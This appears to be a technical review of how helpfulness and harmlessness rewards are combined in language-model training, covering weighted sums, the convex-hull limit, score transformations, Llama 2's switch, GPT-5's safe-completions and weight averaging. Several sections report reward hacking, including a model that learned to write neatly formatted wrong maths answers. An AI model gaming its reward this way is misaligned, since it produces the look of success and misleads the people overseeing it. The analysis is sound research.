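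Even when the mixed models ranked a pair correctly, their scores were closer together than those of the specialised models. The paper describes this as weaker calibration, but smaller gaps can be accurate. Suppose 80% of red-teamers prefer a refusal to the full answer and 80% of helpfulness raters prefer the reverse. If the rater is certain to be a red-teamer, the accurate gap is ln 4, about 1.39. If there is a 20% chance that the rater is a helpfulness rater instead, the probability of preferring the refusal falls to 68%, and the accurate gap is about 0.75. Some of the narrowing may still be an error, since Bai and colleagues found their own mixed model slightly under-confident.

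### Looking inside the networks

Tanwar and Atanasova then looked for the neurons (individual units in a network's layers) that mattered most for each objective. They ran helpfulness data through the helpfulness models and harmlessness data through the harmlessness models, and picked the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation. To see what these neurons did, they ablated them, which means setting their activations to zero.

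Ablating the harmlessness neurons in the harmlessness models lowered accuracy on harmlessness tasks by 12 points on average and slightly raised it on helpfulness tasks. Ablating the helpfulness neurons in the helpfulness models lowered accuracy on helpfulness tasks by 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tasks by about 5. The paper concludes that each set of neurons supports its own objective and inhibits the other.

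A simpler explanation is that ablation made the models less decisive. In the harmlessness models, accuracy on XSTest fell from 98.7% to 71.2% where refusal was correct and rose from 5.8% to 32.8% where answering was correct. Both figures moved towards 50%, and the scores bunched up around zero after ablation. General damage to a model with a fixed preference would produce both effects.

The two sets of important neurons overlapped by about 50%, measured as the neurons in both sets divided by the neurons in either. Random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer overlapped by 30%. Ablating the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Ablating the neurons specific to one objective lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points on either type of task.

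The researchers tested whether the shared neurons served the same function for both objectives by patching, which copies activations from one network into another while the second processes text. They patched the shared neurons of a mixed model with activations from the helpfulness model, then separately with activations from the harmlessness model. They scored each task +1 if both patches moved accuracy in the same direction, −1 if in opposite directions and 0 if neither had an effect.

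On harmlessness tasks the average was −0.500, versus +0.375 for randomly chosen neurons. If every patch had some effect, the two patches pushed in opposite directions about three quarters of the time, versus just under a third for random neurons. On helpfulness tasks the average was only −0.039, versus +0.088 for random neurons. The evidence that shared neurons carry conflicting information therefore comes almost entirely from the harmlessness tasks, where the choice is mostly between refusing and answering.

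### Does interference count for or against a learned trade-off?

If a network computed helpfulness and harmlessness in two separate groups of neurons and its last layer added their outputs, the objectives would not interfere and the reward would be a weighted sum. A non-linear trade-off needs at least some units that depend on both criteria, like the rectifier used to compute the smaller of two scores. We would therefore expect a network that had learned such a trade-off to share some units between the two objectives.

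But shared neurons don't show that the model has learned a non-linear trade-off. A neuron that detects whether a response complies with the request would be useful for judging both helpfulness and harmlessness, and a network could use it purely additively. Patching that neuron from a model that rewards compliance and from one that penalizes it would push the mixed model in opposite directions, as the experiment found.

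The lost accuracy is equally ambiguous, because each test labels responses by only one criterion. A reward model that got the trade-off right and ranked the novelist's partial answer first would lose accuracy on both tests, because a red-teamer would prefer the refusal and a helpfulness rater would prefer the full answer. A confused model would lose accuracy too. The results do count against the idea that end-to-end training preserves everything the specialised models learned, but that is a different claim from the one about the convex-hull limit.

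It would be more informative to find the weighted sum of the two specialised models' scores that best predicts the mixed model's rankings, then examine where its predictions are wrong. If the mixed model systematically ranked good compromises higher than the weighted sum predicts, that would be evidence of a non-linear trade-off. The switching between refusals and answers in the table above is weaker evidence, since a fixed weighted sum can also produce it.

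### Do the results carry over to larger models?

The largest model in the experiment has 1.7 billion parameters, and the reward models that Zheng and colleagues tested have between 8 and 27 billion. Within the SmolLM2 family, the cost of mixing the objectives falls quickly with size:

| SmolLM2 size (parameters) | Accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF data: specialised models, average | Accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF data: mixed model | Mixed model prefers refusal on dangerous requests |
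|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 70.5% | 64.4% | 15.3% |
| 360 million | 72.5% | 68.5% | 35.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 74.1% | 73.2% | 69.0% |

For SmolLM2, the gap in accuracy shrinks from about 6 points to 1 as the models get larger. GPT-2 shows no such trend, with gaps of 4.8, 3.5 and 5.9 points from the smallest model to the largest, though the largest varied most between seeds. The SmolLM2 results agree with what Bai and colleagues found in models of up to 52 billion parameters, so the loss of accuracy probably affects mostly small models.

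The internal findings are harder to extrapolate. Ablating the mixed model's most active neurons lowered accuracy on harmlessness tasks by 27.6 points at the largest SmolLM2 size and 9.5 points at the smallest. So the larger model relied more on these neurons, even though mixing the objectives reduced its performance less. These results don't show whether much larger networks keep the two criteria separate, combine them additively or do something else.

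*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence on larger models, using a benchmark of over 18,000 pairs of responses, mostly to requests from real users. GPT-4 labelled the pairs by listing five features that a good response to each request should have and scoring the responses against them. The harmlessness labels reflect more than whether a response refuses, so they can rank the better of two harmless responses higher. For example, according to the paper, a request about violent crime calls for a firm refusal, whereas one about self-harm also calls for care.

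A reward model therefore can't do well on these pairs just by detecting refusals, and the harmlessness label includes some of what people normally call helpfulness. This makes the labels easier to dispute. Human annotators agreed with 78% of a sample of them, compared with 89.1% for an older benchmark whose safety pairs compare a refusal with a harmful answer.

Zhou and colleagues report a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. Among the ten best reward models, rankings on the two goals had a correlation of −0.57. For example, Eurus-RM-7B was among the best at judging helpfulness but average on harmlessness, and Starling-RM-34B was the other way round.

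This correlation is weak evidence of a conflict. A model that is poor at one goal can only get into the top ten by being good at the other, so selecting the top ten tends to create a negative correlation even if none exists among the models overall. Across all 19 models on the leaderboard, those that are better at judging helpfulness are generally better at judging harmlessness too. The two rankings have a correlation of about +0.67 when we average each model's two accuracy scores for each goal.

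The correlation also compares different reward models, whereas a trade-off concerns how one reward model ranks different responses. But the benchmark may help explain why Tulu ranked full compliance first on CASE-Bench whatever the motive. Tulu got only 54.5% of the benchmark's harmlessness pairs right, barely better than guessing, so its preference for full answers may reflect a failure to recognise harm more than how it weighs harm against helpfulness.

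### Why trained behaviour is indirect evidence

A language model's reward may allow compromises even if the model rarely makes them after training, as Plaut (2026) shows in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*. The study used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model acts as an agent with simulated tools. In one task, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug without saying by how much. Guessing the new dose and entering it is unsafe, so a better agent first finds out the right dose or asks.

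Plaut collected 3,888 attempts by 27 models. Evaluator models scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness. Plaut turned the scores into preference pairs and used them to train four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with direct preference optimisation. He trained some on safety, some on helpfulness, some on one and then the other, and some on the average of the two scores. Direct preference optimisation, a method from Rafailov and colleagues, fits a policy without a separate reward model.

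Across all these versions, safety rose as helpfulness fell, roughly along a single straight line (R² = 0.77). Training on both objectives at once only produced another point on that line. Yet the preference data contained attempts that were good on both, and the two scores were almost uncorrelated in it (R² = 0.01). One evaluator rated the attempts from GPT-5.1 at about 2.6 for helpfulness and 2.5 for safety on average.

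The convex-hull limit can't explain this result. An agent that gathers information and then acts safely typically gets the maximum score of 3 on both criteria, so it would rank highest under any weighted sum. Something in the training must have kept the models from learning to behave that way.

The way the study chose its combined pairs may explain the poor result. The preferred attempt's average score had to be at least 2 points higher than the rejected one's. According to the paper's table of typical scores, a total refusal gets 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, an average of 1.5. Scores run from 0 to 3, so no attempt can average 2 points more or less than that, and typical refusals never appeared in the combined pairs. An unsafe but successful attempt averages 1.5 to 2, too high to be rejected in favour of even a perfect one. The training data therefore contained hardly any pairs in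 which an attempt that did well on both criteria was preferred to one that did well on only one. Plaut notes that there were far fewer combined pairs than pairs for either criterion alone, and gives this as a possible reason for the poor result, along with limits of the training method and a real conflict between safety and helpfulness.

The order of training also mattered. On average, 84% of the safety gains survived later training on helpfulness, but only 4% to 11% of the helpfulness gains survived later training on safety. In theory the order should make no difference. Applying the closed form once for each criterion gives a policy proportional to

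$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{(r_{\text{safety}}+r_{\text{helpful}})/\beta}$$

whichever comes first. The large difference in practice means that the trained policies were not at this optimum, so their behaviour can't be read as a direct record of the preferences they were trained on.

The same caution applies to the nine language models whose own responses Zheng and colleagues classified. Those models rarely used partial compliance, which the researchers attribute partly to reward models that undervalue it. But Zheng and colleagues did not train any language model on those reward models, so this explanation is a guess.

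Even when a policy is exactly optimal, we can infer its reward only if we know the starting model. Suppose a trained model gives the novelist the full answer 45% of the time, the refusal 45% and the partial answer 10%, with β = 0.1. If the starting model gave all three equally often, the partial answer's reward must be about 0.15 lower than the others'. If the starting model gave the partial answer only 1% of the time and split the rest evenly, the partial answer's reward must be about 0.24 higher.

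## Can separate reward models escape the limit with a different combining rule?

The claim's second proposition involves both separate models and a linear combination, but only the linear combination causes the convex-hull limit. If two separate networks each give the novelist's partial answer 0.4, it can still rank first when the developer multiplies their outputs or takes the smaller one. Developers have used several such rules on real language models, but researchers have rarely compared them with a well-tuned weighted sum.

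### Rescaling the scores before adding them

Whether a response is unsupported depends on the scale of the scores, so a developer can keep the sum and bend the scales. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a particular bend from a definition of success. They call a response good on a criterion if a rater would prefer it to a chosen reference response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this is σ(h − h_ref) for helpfulness and σ(s − s_ref) for harmlessness. If the two judgements are independent once the response is fixed, the probability that the response is good on both criteria is the product of the two. The logarithm of that product is a sum:

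$$u=\log\sigma(h-h_{\text{ref}})+\log\sigma(s-s_{\text{ref}})$$

The combining rule uses a logarithm because the closed form for the best policy exponentiates the reward. With β = 1, training on u multiplies each response's starting probability by its probability of being good on both criteria. The trained model then behaves like the starting model with every response that fails either test discarded, so the sum acts as a logical AND.

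The transformed score is nearly a straight line well below the reference and nearly flat well above it. Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With raw scores and β = 1, training multiplies the odds of the second response relative to the first by about 10. With transformed scores, it multiplies them by 1.01. The paper also compares a response that beats each reference 90% of the time with one that beats one reference 99% of the time and the other 45%. Their raw scores have the same sum, but training on the transformed sum favours the balanced response by a factor of about 1.8.

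The illustrative scores for the novelist are too close together for the transformation to have much effect. Read as log-odds, they differ by at most 1, and the curve is almost straight over such a short range. The partial answer ranks first only if both reference points are below about −1.1, and then by a tiny margin. Multiplying every score by five gives (5, 0) for the full answer, (0, 5) for the refusal and (2, 2) for the partial answer. No weighted sum ranks the partial answer first with these scores either. With both references at 2, however, its probability of being good on both criteria is 25%, compared with 11% for each of the others. If all three answers start out equally likely and β = 1, the trained policy gives the partial answer 52% of the time, compared with 16% if it were trained on the sum of the raw scores. Raising both references above about 4.15 puts the partial answer last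 again, because most of the scores are then on the straight part of the curve.

The independence assumption is doubtful for an answer like this one. A rater who thinks it contains real detail will tend to call it both helpful and harmful, while a rater who finds it vague will tend to call it unhelpful and harmless. In the extreme case, half of the raters pass it only on helpfulness and the other half only on harmlessness, so nobody passes it on both, but the formula would still give 25%.

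Wang and colleagues tested the rule with two small reward models (220 million parameters each) trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They used the reward models to train a small version of Google's PaLM 2, and scored its responses with a larger reward model. For the baseline, they tried nine weights between 0.1 and 0.9 and kept the best one. A response counted as a success if it beat the starting model's median on both criteria.

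The transformed sum did better than the best weighted sum at every distance from the starting model. It also did better when the researchers skipped training, drew up to 191 responses and kept the one with the highest combined reward. The second result is more informative about the combining rule because it used no training algorithm. Among trained policies, the gap was much larger for those that had moved far from the starting model. The researchers attribute this to reward hacking under the raw scores, in which the policy exploits errors in the reward model. Policies trained on the transformed sum also tended to have similar scores on both criteria, whereas the weighted sum often produced a high score on one and a low score on the other.

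This is the best evidence that a non-linear rule over separate scores changes what a language model does. But the measure of success was itself a logical AND, with thresholds much like those in the transformed reward, so it favored that reward over the weighted sum. The judge was also a reward model trained on the same comparisons, and the policy's training prompts came only from the helpfulness data, which contains few dangerous requests.

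*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* uses a different bend, named after the Inada conditions in economics. These describe a person for whom the first piece of bread is worth a great deal and each further piece is worth less. For a reward r and a threshold τ, the transformation is

$$T(r)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{(r-\tau+1)^{1-\gamma}-1}{1-\gamma} & \text{if } r>\tau\\[2ex] k\,(r-\tau) & \text{if } r\le\tau\end{cases}$$

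where γ sets how quickly gains above the threshold lose value and k sets how steeply the reward falls below it. At γ = 1 the upper part becomes ln(r − τ + 1). The researchers searched a small grid of settings and chose τ = 0, γ = 1 and k = 2. They transformed only the harmlessness score and added it to the raw helpfulness score.

If we apply those settings to the novelist's illustrative scores, the full answer gets 1, the partial answer 0.74 and the refusal 0.69. With a threshold of 0.4, the refusal scores highest, at 0.47, and the partial answer gets 0.40. No threshold puts the partial answer first while k is 2 and helpfulness is untransformed. Transforming both scores with a threshold of 0.4 does put it first, with a score of 0 against −0.33 for the other two. So a non-linear rule can in principle select an unsupported response, but a particular version may not.

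The policy and both reward models started from Gemma 2B, a small Google model, and a larger Gemma model judged the results. Leaving out ties, the judge picked the transformed version over a plain sum 75% of the time on harmlessness and 52% of the time on helpfulness. The paper's average preference score for harmlessness, which counts ties as half, was only 0.61, so more than half of those comparisons were ties. Removing the extra penalty below the threshold made helpfulness drop severely, because the policy often avoided answering. Removing the flattening above the threshold made little difference.

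The baseline was an equal-weight sum, and the researchers did not report tuning the weights. Doubling the slope of the harmlessness score below a threshold is much like giving harmlessness more weight there. A weighted sum that favoured harmlessness might have achieved some of the same improvement, so this result is weaker evidence for a non-linear rule than the experiment by Wang and colleagues.

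### Switching from one score to the other

Meta's Llama 2, a family of language models from 2023, had separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and its developers used a switch in place of a sum. With both scores on a scale from 0 to 1, the rule was

$$r=\begin{cases}s & \text{if the prompt is tagged as potentially unsafe, or } s<0.15\\ h & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the novelist's request has no tag. The full answer has a safety score of 0, so the rule uses that score. The refusal is safe, so the rule uses its helpfulness score, which is also 0. The partial answer gets 0.4 and wins. If the request does have a tag, the rule uses only safety scores, and the refusal wins with a score of 1. The outcome depends entirely on whether someone tagged a question about a bank robbery in a novel as potentially unsafe.

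The switch treats points on the two scales as interchangeable, which leads to some odd rankings. A dangerous answer with a safety score of 0.14 gets a higher reward than a safe but useless answer with a helpfulness score of 0.05. If an equally useless answer's safety score rises from 0.14 to 0.16, its reward falls from 0.14 to 0.05. The same change raises the reward of a very helpful answer from 0.14 to 0.9. A small error in the safety score can therefore change the reward a lot near the 0.15 cutoff, but hardly at all elsewhere.

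### Multiplying the scores

OpenAI multiplied the separate rewards together to train GPT-5. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain that they wanted to fix a problem with earlier OpenAI models, which had learned either to comply with a request or to refuse it, depending on the user's apparent intent. In one of the paper's examples, the older model o3 fully answered a technical question about igniting a material used in fireworks but refused when the same question was worded more suspiciously, even though the information would have been equally dangerous in both cases.

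Their method, safe-completions, bases the reward on the answer. One model scores how well the response follows OpenAI's written safety policy, with 1 for full compliance, 0 for a serious violation and values in between for borderline cases. Another scores helpfulness from 0 to 1. For prompts that raise safety issues, the reward is

$$r=h\cdot s$$

On the illustrative scores, this rule ranks the partial answer first and gives the refusal 0. In practice, the refusal would usually score more than 0, because the helpfulness model also gives credit for what the paper calls indirect helpfulness, such as explaining a refusal well or offering safe alternatives. If such a refusal scores 0.3 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, its reward is 0.3, and the partial answer, with a helpfulness of 0.4, beats it only if its safety score is above 0.75. The rule has no explicit weight, but the grading of borderline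 violations affects the ranking much as a weight would.

OpenAI also rewrote the policy for crime-related requests. An answer now counts as unsafe if it would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act, but general information is allowed. In the paper's example, the model may give a broad overview of car thieves' common methods. If a user states an intention to cause harm, the model should refuse to give even general information.

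Under that policy, the novelist's partial answer might well be fully safe, with scores of (0.4, 1). It would then be as safe as the refusal and more helpful, and a weighted sum would also rank it first for any positive weight on helpfulness below 0.625. Many of the partial answers that seem to result from multiplying the scores could therefore result from the new definition of safety.

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues trained two otherwise similar models, one with safe-completions and one with refusal training, and tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completions model was safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent is unclear. The two were about equally safe on benign and malicious prompts, except that the safe-completions model was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity.

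Among the responses graded safe, average helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious prompts, and by less for the others. Much of the rise for malicious prompts may come from better refusals, because the scale gives 1 to a bare refusal and 2 to one that adds safety advice. The grader was a language model, but human reviewers reached similar conclusions on 2,000 prompts. None of them saw OpenAI's policy or knew which model had written which response:

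| Human judgement | Refusal training | Safe-completions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of responses rated safe or borderline safe | 87% | 90% |
| Share of comparisons in which the response was more helpful | 30% | 53% |

Reviewers also preferred safe-completions when asked to weigh helpfulness and harm together. The share of responses they rated clearly unsafe was a third lower.

The comparison supports the safe-completions method as a whole more than it supports multiplying the two scores. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers had already taught the safe-completions model to choose between a direct answer, a high-level answer and a refusal with alternatives, while they had taught the other model only to comply or refuse. Neither model was trained on a weighted sum of the same two scores, so the experiment can't show that multiplying works better than adding. The paper, from August 2025,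 is evidence about how OpenAI trained GPT-5, not about its later models.

### Capping average harm

Safe RLHF (2023), the method that adjusts its penalty for harm during training, has a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. To keep the average cost below a cap, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}]-\lambda\left(\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}]-\text{cap}\right)$$

and raises the multiplier λ when the average cost is above the cap, or lowers it when the cost is below. At any given moment λ is just a number, so the policy is learning to maximise reward minus λ times cost. That ranks responses in the same way as a weighted sum with w = 1/(1 + λ). Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point about a constrained method for training simulated robots, whose objective they call linear scalarisation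 with weights that change during training.

Changing the weights does not help the partial answer. If cost is 1 minus harmlessness, the full answer scores 1 − λ, the refusal scores 0 and the partial answer scores 0.4 − 0.6λ. The partial answer needs λ below two thirds to beat the refusal and above 1.5 to beat the full answer, so no adjustment of λ during training can satisfy both conditions.

Suppose the cap on average cost is 0.6, which the partial answer meets exactly. Without the drift penalty, the best policy gives the full answer 60% of the time and refuses 40%. Its average cost is the same as the partial answer's, but its average helpfulness is 0.6 rather than 0.4. This is the coin flip again, and it is the right solution if the developer cares about average harm. A cap on the cost of each individual response would rule out the full answer, and the best policy would then give the partial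 answer, which is more helpful than refusing.

### Letting the weights depend on the prompt

A fixed weight is the same for a question about baking as for one about explosives. ArmoRM (2024), a reward model that scores responses on 19 qualities, instead uses a small additional network to set the weight of each quality based on the prompt. *Pragma-VL* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to helpfulness and harmlessness, for models that take both images and text.

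Wen and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the training data. It gave each response a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score from −2 to 2, and chose one of five pairs of weights for the two scores. A request that raises no safety concern might get (1, 0), while a neutral one gets (0.5, 0.5). GPT-4o did this five times. To stop the reward model from learning only a few fixed weights, the researchers then shifted the weight by a partly random amount towards whichever score the five attempts agreed on more.

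If the weight depends only on the prompt, all responses to the novelist share one value of w. The partial answer loses whether w is 0.8 because he seems honest or 0.2 because he does not. Making the weight depend on the prompt can lead to a more sensible choice between the full answer and the refusal than a fixed weight would, but the convex-hull limit still applies within each prompt.

A weight that also depended on the response could remove the limit. The partial answer gets 0.4 at any weight, so it would win if the weight on helpfulness were below 0.4 for the full answer and above 0.6 for the refusal. Wen and colleagues attach their weights to individual responses, and their random adjustment can give two responses to the same prompt different weights. But they describe the weights as reflecting the query, and they intend the adjustment to make the labels more robust, so any such effect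 would be accidental.

The paper also compares three designs for the reward model, all starting from the same 7-billion-parameter network. The single design outputs one overall score. The sequential design first learns to predict helpfulness and harmlessness, then freezes those parts and trains a small network to combine the two predictions. The parallel design learns the separate scores and the overall score together. The table shows how often each ranked two responses correctly by the weighted score, for pairs whose labelled scores differed by at least 2 or at least 4 points:

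| Design | Difference of at least 2 | Difference of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 79.1% | 81.4% |
| Sequential | 85.5% | 86.8% |
| Parallel | 96.3% | 98.7% |

This is a rare direct comparison between a single reward model and one with separate scores, and the single model did worst by a wide margin. This suggests that an end-to-end model may need more data to learn a trade-off without access to the separate scores. But the researchers constructed GPT-4o's labels as weighted sums, and the parallel design also produces a weighted score, so that design matched how the labels were made. The experiment therefore can't show which design would do best if people's real trade-offs were non-linear.

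The sequential result is also weak evidence against non-linear rules. The small combining network could have learned a non-linear rule, and it performed worse than the parallel design, but it worked from frozen scores whose errors it could not correct. The sequential design's helpfulness and harmlessness predictions were also somewhat less accurate, at 92.6% and 87.9% for differences of at least 2, compared with 94.6% and 92.6% for the parallel design. Because the two designs differ in both the combining rule and the training method, the comparison can't isolate the effect of either.

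### Where fixed weights remain in use

Despite these alternatives, developers who train language models on several rewards at once still commonly add up the rewards with fixed weights, according to *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026).

One place where weighted sums appear is in rubric-based rewards. A rubric is a list of explicit criteria, such as correctness or relevance, and a language model scores each response against them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives a simple form of the resulting reward:

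$$r=w_1\phi_1+w_2\phi_2+\dots$$

where each φ is the score on one criterion. The formula looks like the last layer of a single reward model, but here a person can read what each feature means.

That paper is about when chatbots should use what they remember about a user, not about safety, but it shows how developers can learn the weights from overall judgements instead of choosing them. Participants compared two answers to their own questions, one written with access to their personal information and one without. The researchers fitted weights for 12 criteria to 291 clear preferences. The weighted criteria predicted new participants' choices with 72.8% accuracy, compared with 59.6% for a language model asked to judge directly. With a dozen or so numbers to learn, a few hundred comparisons were enough to beat that baseline.

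The convex-hull limit applies to a rubric too, but adding a criterion can change which responses are unsupported. Suppose the rubric has a third item, "gives useful background without a workable plan", on which the partial answer scores 1 and the other two score 0. With equal weights, the partial answer totals 1.8 and the others total 1 each. A linear rule can now select the desired compromise because the developer has added a criterion that describes it.

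### When adding up rewards leads training astray

Yuan, Fan and colleagues report a failure of fixed weights that looks like the convex-hull limit but has a different cause. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with separate rewards for a correct answer, the required format and an acceptable length. With equal weights, the model learned to write short, neatly formatted, wrong answers. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090.

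The averages over three sets of test problems, on a scale from 0 to 100, show the same thing:

| Model | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Trained with equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Trained with adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

The paper calls this aggregation-induced reward hacking, because each reward measured something reasonable and the problem came from adding them. A wrong answer in the right format and length gets two of the three available points. Once nearly all the sampled answers are like this, the model has few correct ones to learn from.

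Training failed to produce answers that satisfy all three criteria, even though such answers have the highest total under any positive weights. The convex-hull limit therefore can't be the cause. Plaut's agents similarly failed to act both safely and helpfully, although doing so would have earned them the highest combined score.

The proposed remedy is to adjust the weights during training, raising the weight of a reward that lags behind the others, varies a lot or has stopped improving, and lowering the weight of one that is already high and stable. As with Safe RLHF, the reward is still a weighted sum at every step. Accuracy rose well above its level before training. The model trained with equal weights was less accurate but had a higher mean across the three criteria, which is what those weights were meant to optimise. This result supports choosing different weights as much as changing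 them during training, but a fixed sum that gave accuracy twice the weight of each other reward reached only 45.9% accuracy.

The effect also depended on the training algorithm. These results come from GRPO, the method that Takakura and colleagues adapted. With PPO (proximal policy optimisation), another common algorithm, accuracy was 54.3% with equal weights and 57.8% with adaptive weights. When the researchers trained models for helpfulness, correctness and coherence using scores from ArmoRM, adaptive weights raised the average only from 78.9 to 79.5 out of 100. Those three scores mostly rise together, whereas helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict. The paper leaves safety training to future work.

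### Non-linear rules that failed in training

An appendix to the paper by Ambadkar and colleagues contains the most direct evidence against non-linear rules. They trained simulated robots to balance objectives such as speed and energy use, and tried several non-linear rules, hoping to reach compromises that weighted sums miss. Each made training unstable or worked no better than a linear rule.

Their explanation concerns clipping in PPO. PPO estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average, then makes good actions more likely and bad ones less likely. Clipping makes it ignore any further gain once an action's probability has moved by more than a set proportion, often 20%. This limit suits updates whose size is proportional to the advantage, and the non-linear rules broke that proportionality.

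One rule replaced the sum of the objectives' training signals L₁, L₂ and so on with

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\log\sum_i e^{\tau w_i L_i}$$

where τ controls how far the rule departs from a sum. At low values, the rule was practically linear and brought no benefit. At high values, almost all the weight went to one objective, and the updates became too large. (The paper says this rule emphasises whichever objective is doing worst. If the signals are quantities to maximise, as in the main text, the formula appears to emphasise the largest one instead.) Another rule gave more weight to objectives that were close to their worst acceptable level, which magnified small errors in the estimates of how well each was doing. A third added the distance to a known good solution to every action's advantage. That distance was the same for all actions in a given situation, so it said nothing about which action to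 take.

These failures suggest that putting a non-linear rule inside the training algorithm is risky, but they have less bearing on the rules that developers use for language models. The transformed sum, the Llama 2 switch and the product all combine the scores into an ordinary reward first, and PPO then computes advantages from it as usual. Wang and colleagues trained with PPO and the log-sigmoid rule without running into this instability. The appendix also gives no figures for the failed experiments, so it is hard to tell how thoroughly the researchers tuned them.

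The paper's main method shows a different benefit of keeping objectives separate. Suppose an action has an advantage of +1 on one objective and −0.9 on the other, which average to 0.05 with equal weights. If the action's probability has already risen past the clipping limit, PPO makes no further change, because the average is positive. Clipping each objective separately stops the upward push from the first objective but keeps the downward push from the second, which lowers the probability with a strength of 0.45. On a simulated humanoid robot, clipping separately raised the paper's main measure of how many good trade-offs the agent could reach from 1.50 to 3.76. The rule is still linear and subject to the convex-hull limit, but a single reward model can't support this method because it supplies only one number to clip.

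### Who chooses the rule?

An explicit rule over two scores is easy to inspect. If a chatbot keeps refusing the novelist, a developer can look up the scores of all three answers and see whether the harmlessness model scored the partial answer incorrectly or the rule ranked it too low. The developer can also move a threshold and retrain the policy without collecting new comparisons. With a single reward model, the developer can see only that the refusal scored higher. Changing that usually means collecting different comparisons or changing their mixture, then retraining the reward model.

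However, someone has to choose the explicit rule, and the available methods do not make that choice look any less arbitrary. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the reference points act as weights, because lowering the reference for one criterion makes it easier to satisfy and shifts training effort to the other. When they trained for both criteria, they took the references from the starting model's own responses, using the median for harmlessness and the 75th percentile for helpfulness. This solves the problem that reward scores have no natural zero point, but it also means that a response to a dangerous request counts as harmless enough if it scores above the starting model's typical response, however harmful that response is.

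Any rule that combines two scores also treats responses with the same scores as equal. A single reward model can learn to score them differently if raters prefer one to the other. For example, one partial answer might openly omit the dangerous steps while another is presented as complete, and people might strongly prefer the first even if both score 0.4 on helpfulness and 0.4 on harmlessness. A developer with separate models would have to notice the difference and add a third score for it.

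A developer can combine the two designs. Wang and colleagues point out that using direct preference optimisation to satisfy several criteria still requires ranking the responses by some combined measure. They suggest scoring the responses with separate models, combining the scores with a rule and ranking them by the result. Pairs drawn from that ranking could also train a single reward model. If the rule multiplied the scores, that model could learn to prefer the partial answer even if no rater had preferred it overall.

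## Does averaging the weights of separately trained models run into the same limit?

A developer can also combine the networks themselves instead of their scores. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, train one policy for each reward, all from the same starting model, and then average the policies' parameters. For helpfulness and harmlessness, the combined policy has parameters

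$$\theta_\lambda=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{helpful}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{harmless}}$$

The developer tries several values of λ between 0 and 1 and keeps the policy that does best on a sample of prompts. This takes two training runs in total, whereas a weighted sum of rewards needs a new run for every weight.

The convex-hull limit on weighted sums need not apply to weight interpolation, even though its last step is also a weighted average. A network's behaviour is not a linear function of its parameters, so the averaged policy need not behave like an average of the original policies.

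It is somewhat surprising that the averaged policy works at all, since averaging networks trained from scratch generally fails. But when networks are fine-tuned from one pretrained model, performance often stays high along the straight line between them in parameter space, a property called linear mode connectivity. Fuller, Green and Shelhamer (2026), in *Self-Soupervision*, warn that "not all models can be mixed" and list only a few cases where the property is known to hold, including fine-tuning on different rewards.

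### What the hypotheses guarantee

Rame and colleagues rest their method on two working hypotheses, which they support mainly by experiment. One, which we can call the straight-line hypothesis, concerns each policy's average score $R_k$ on each criterion $k$:

$$R_k(\theta_\lambda)\;\ge\;(1-\lambda)\,R_k(\theta_{\text{helpful}})+\lambda\,R_k(\theta_{\text{harmless}})$$

One hypothesis is that the averaged policy lies on or above the straight line between the two original policies on a graph of average helpfulness against average harmlessness. The other, the coverage hypothesis, is that as the averaging weight λ runs from 0 to 1, the averaged policies reach every Pareto-optimal pair of average scores.

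Both hypotheses hold exactly in the simple case where each score falls with the squared distance from its own best parameters, at the same rate in every direction. If the parents' mean scores for helpfulness and harmlessness are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the averaged policy with weight λ on the harmlessness parent scores 1 − λ² on helpfulness and 1 − (1 − λ)² on harmlessness. At λ = 0.5 it scores 0.75 on both, above the 0.5 on the straight line between the parents' scores.

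Lemma 1 of the paper states that if the coverage hypothesis holds, then for any user whose reward is a weighted sum of the separate rewards, some λ gives an optimal policy. This follows because a policy that maximises the weighted sum is Pareto-optimal, so by the coverage hypothesis some weight-averaged policy has the same average scores, and therefore the same weighted sum.

The lemma assumes more than its proof needs, since the proof works for any rule that rises with both average scores, including a non-linear one such as the product of two positive averages. But the proof fails when the developer applies a non-linear rule to each response before averaging. Such a rule may prefer a reliable partial answer that scores (0.5, 0.5) to a coin flip between the full answer and the refusal, yet a set of policies with the coin flip but not the partial answer would still satisfy the coverage hypothesis.

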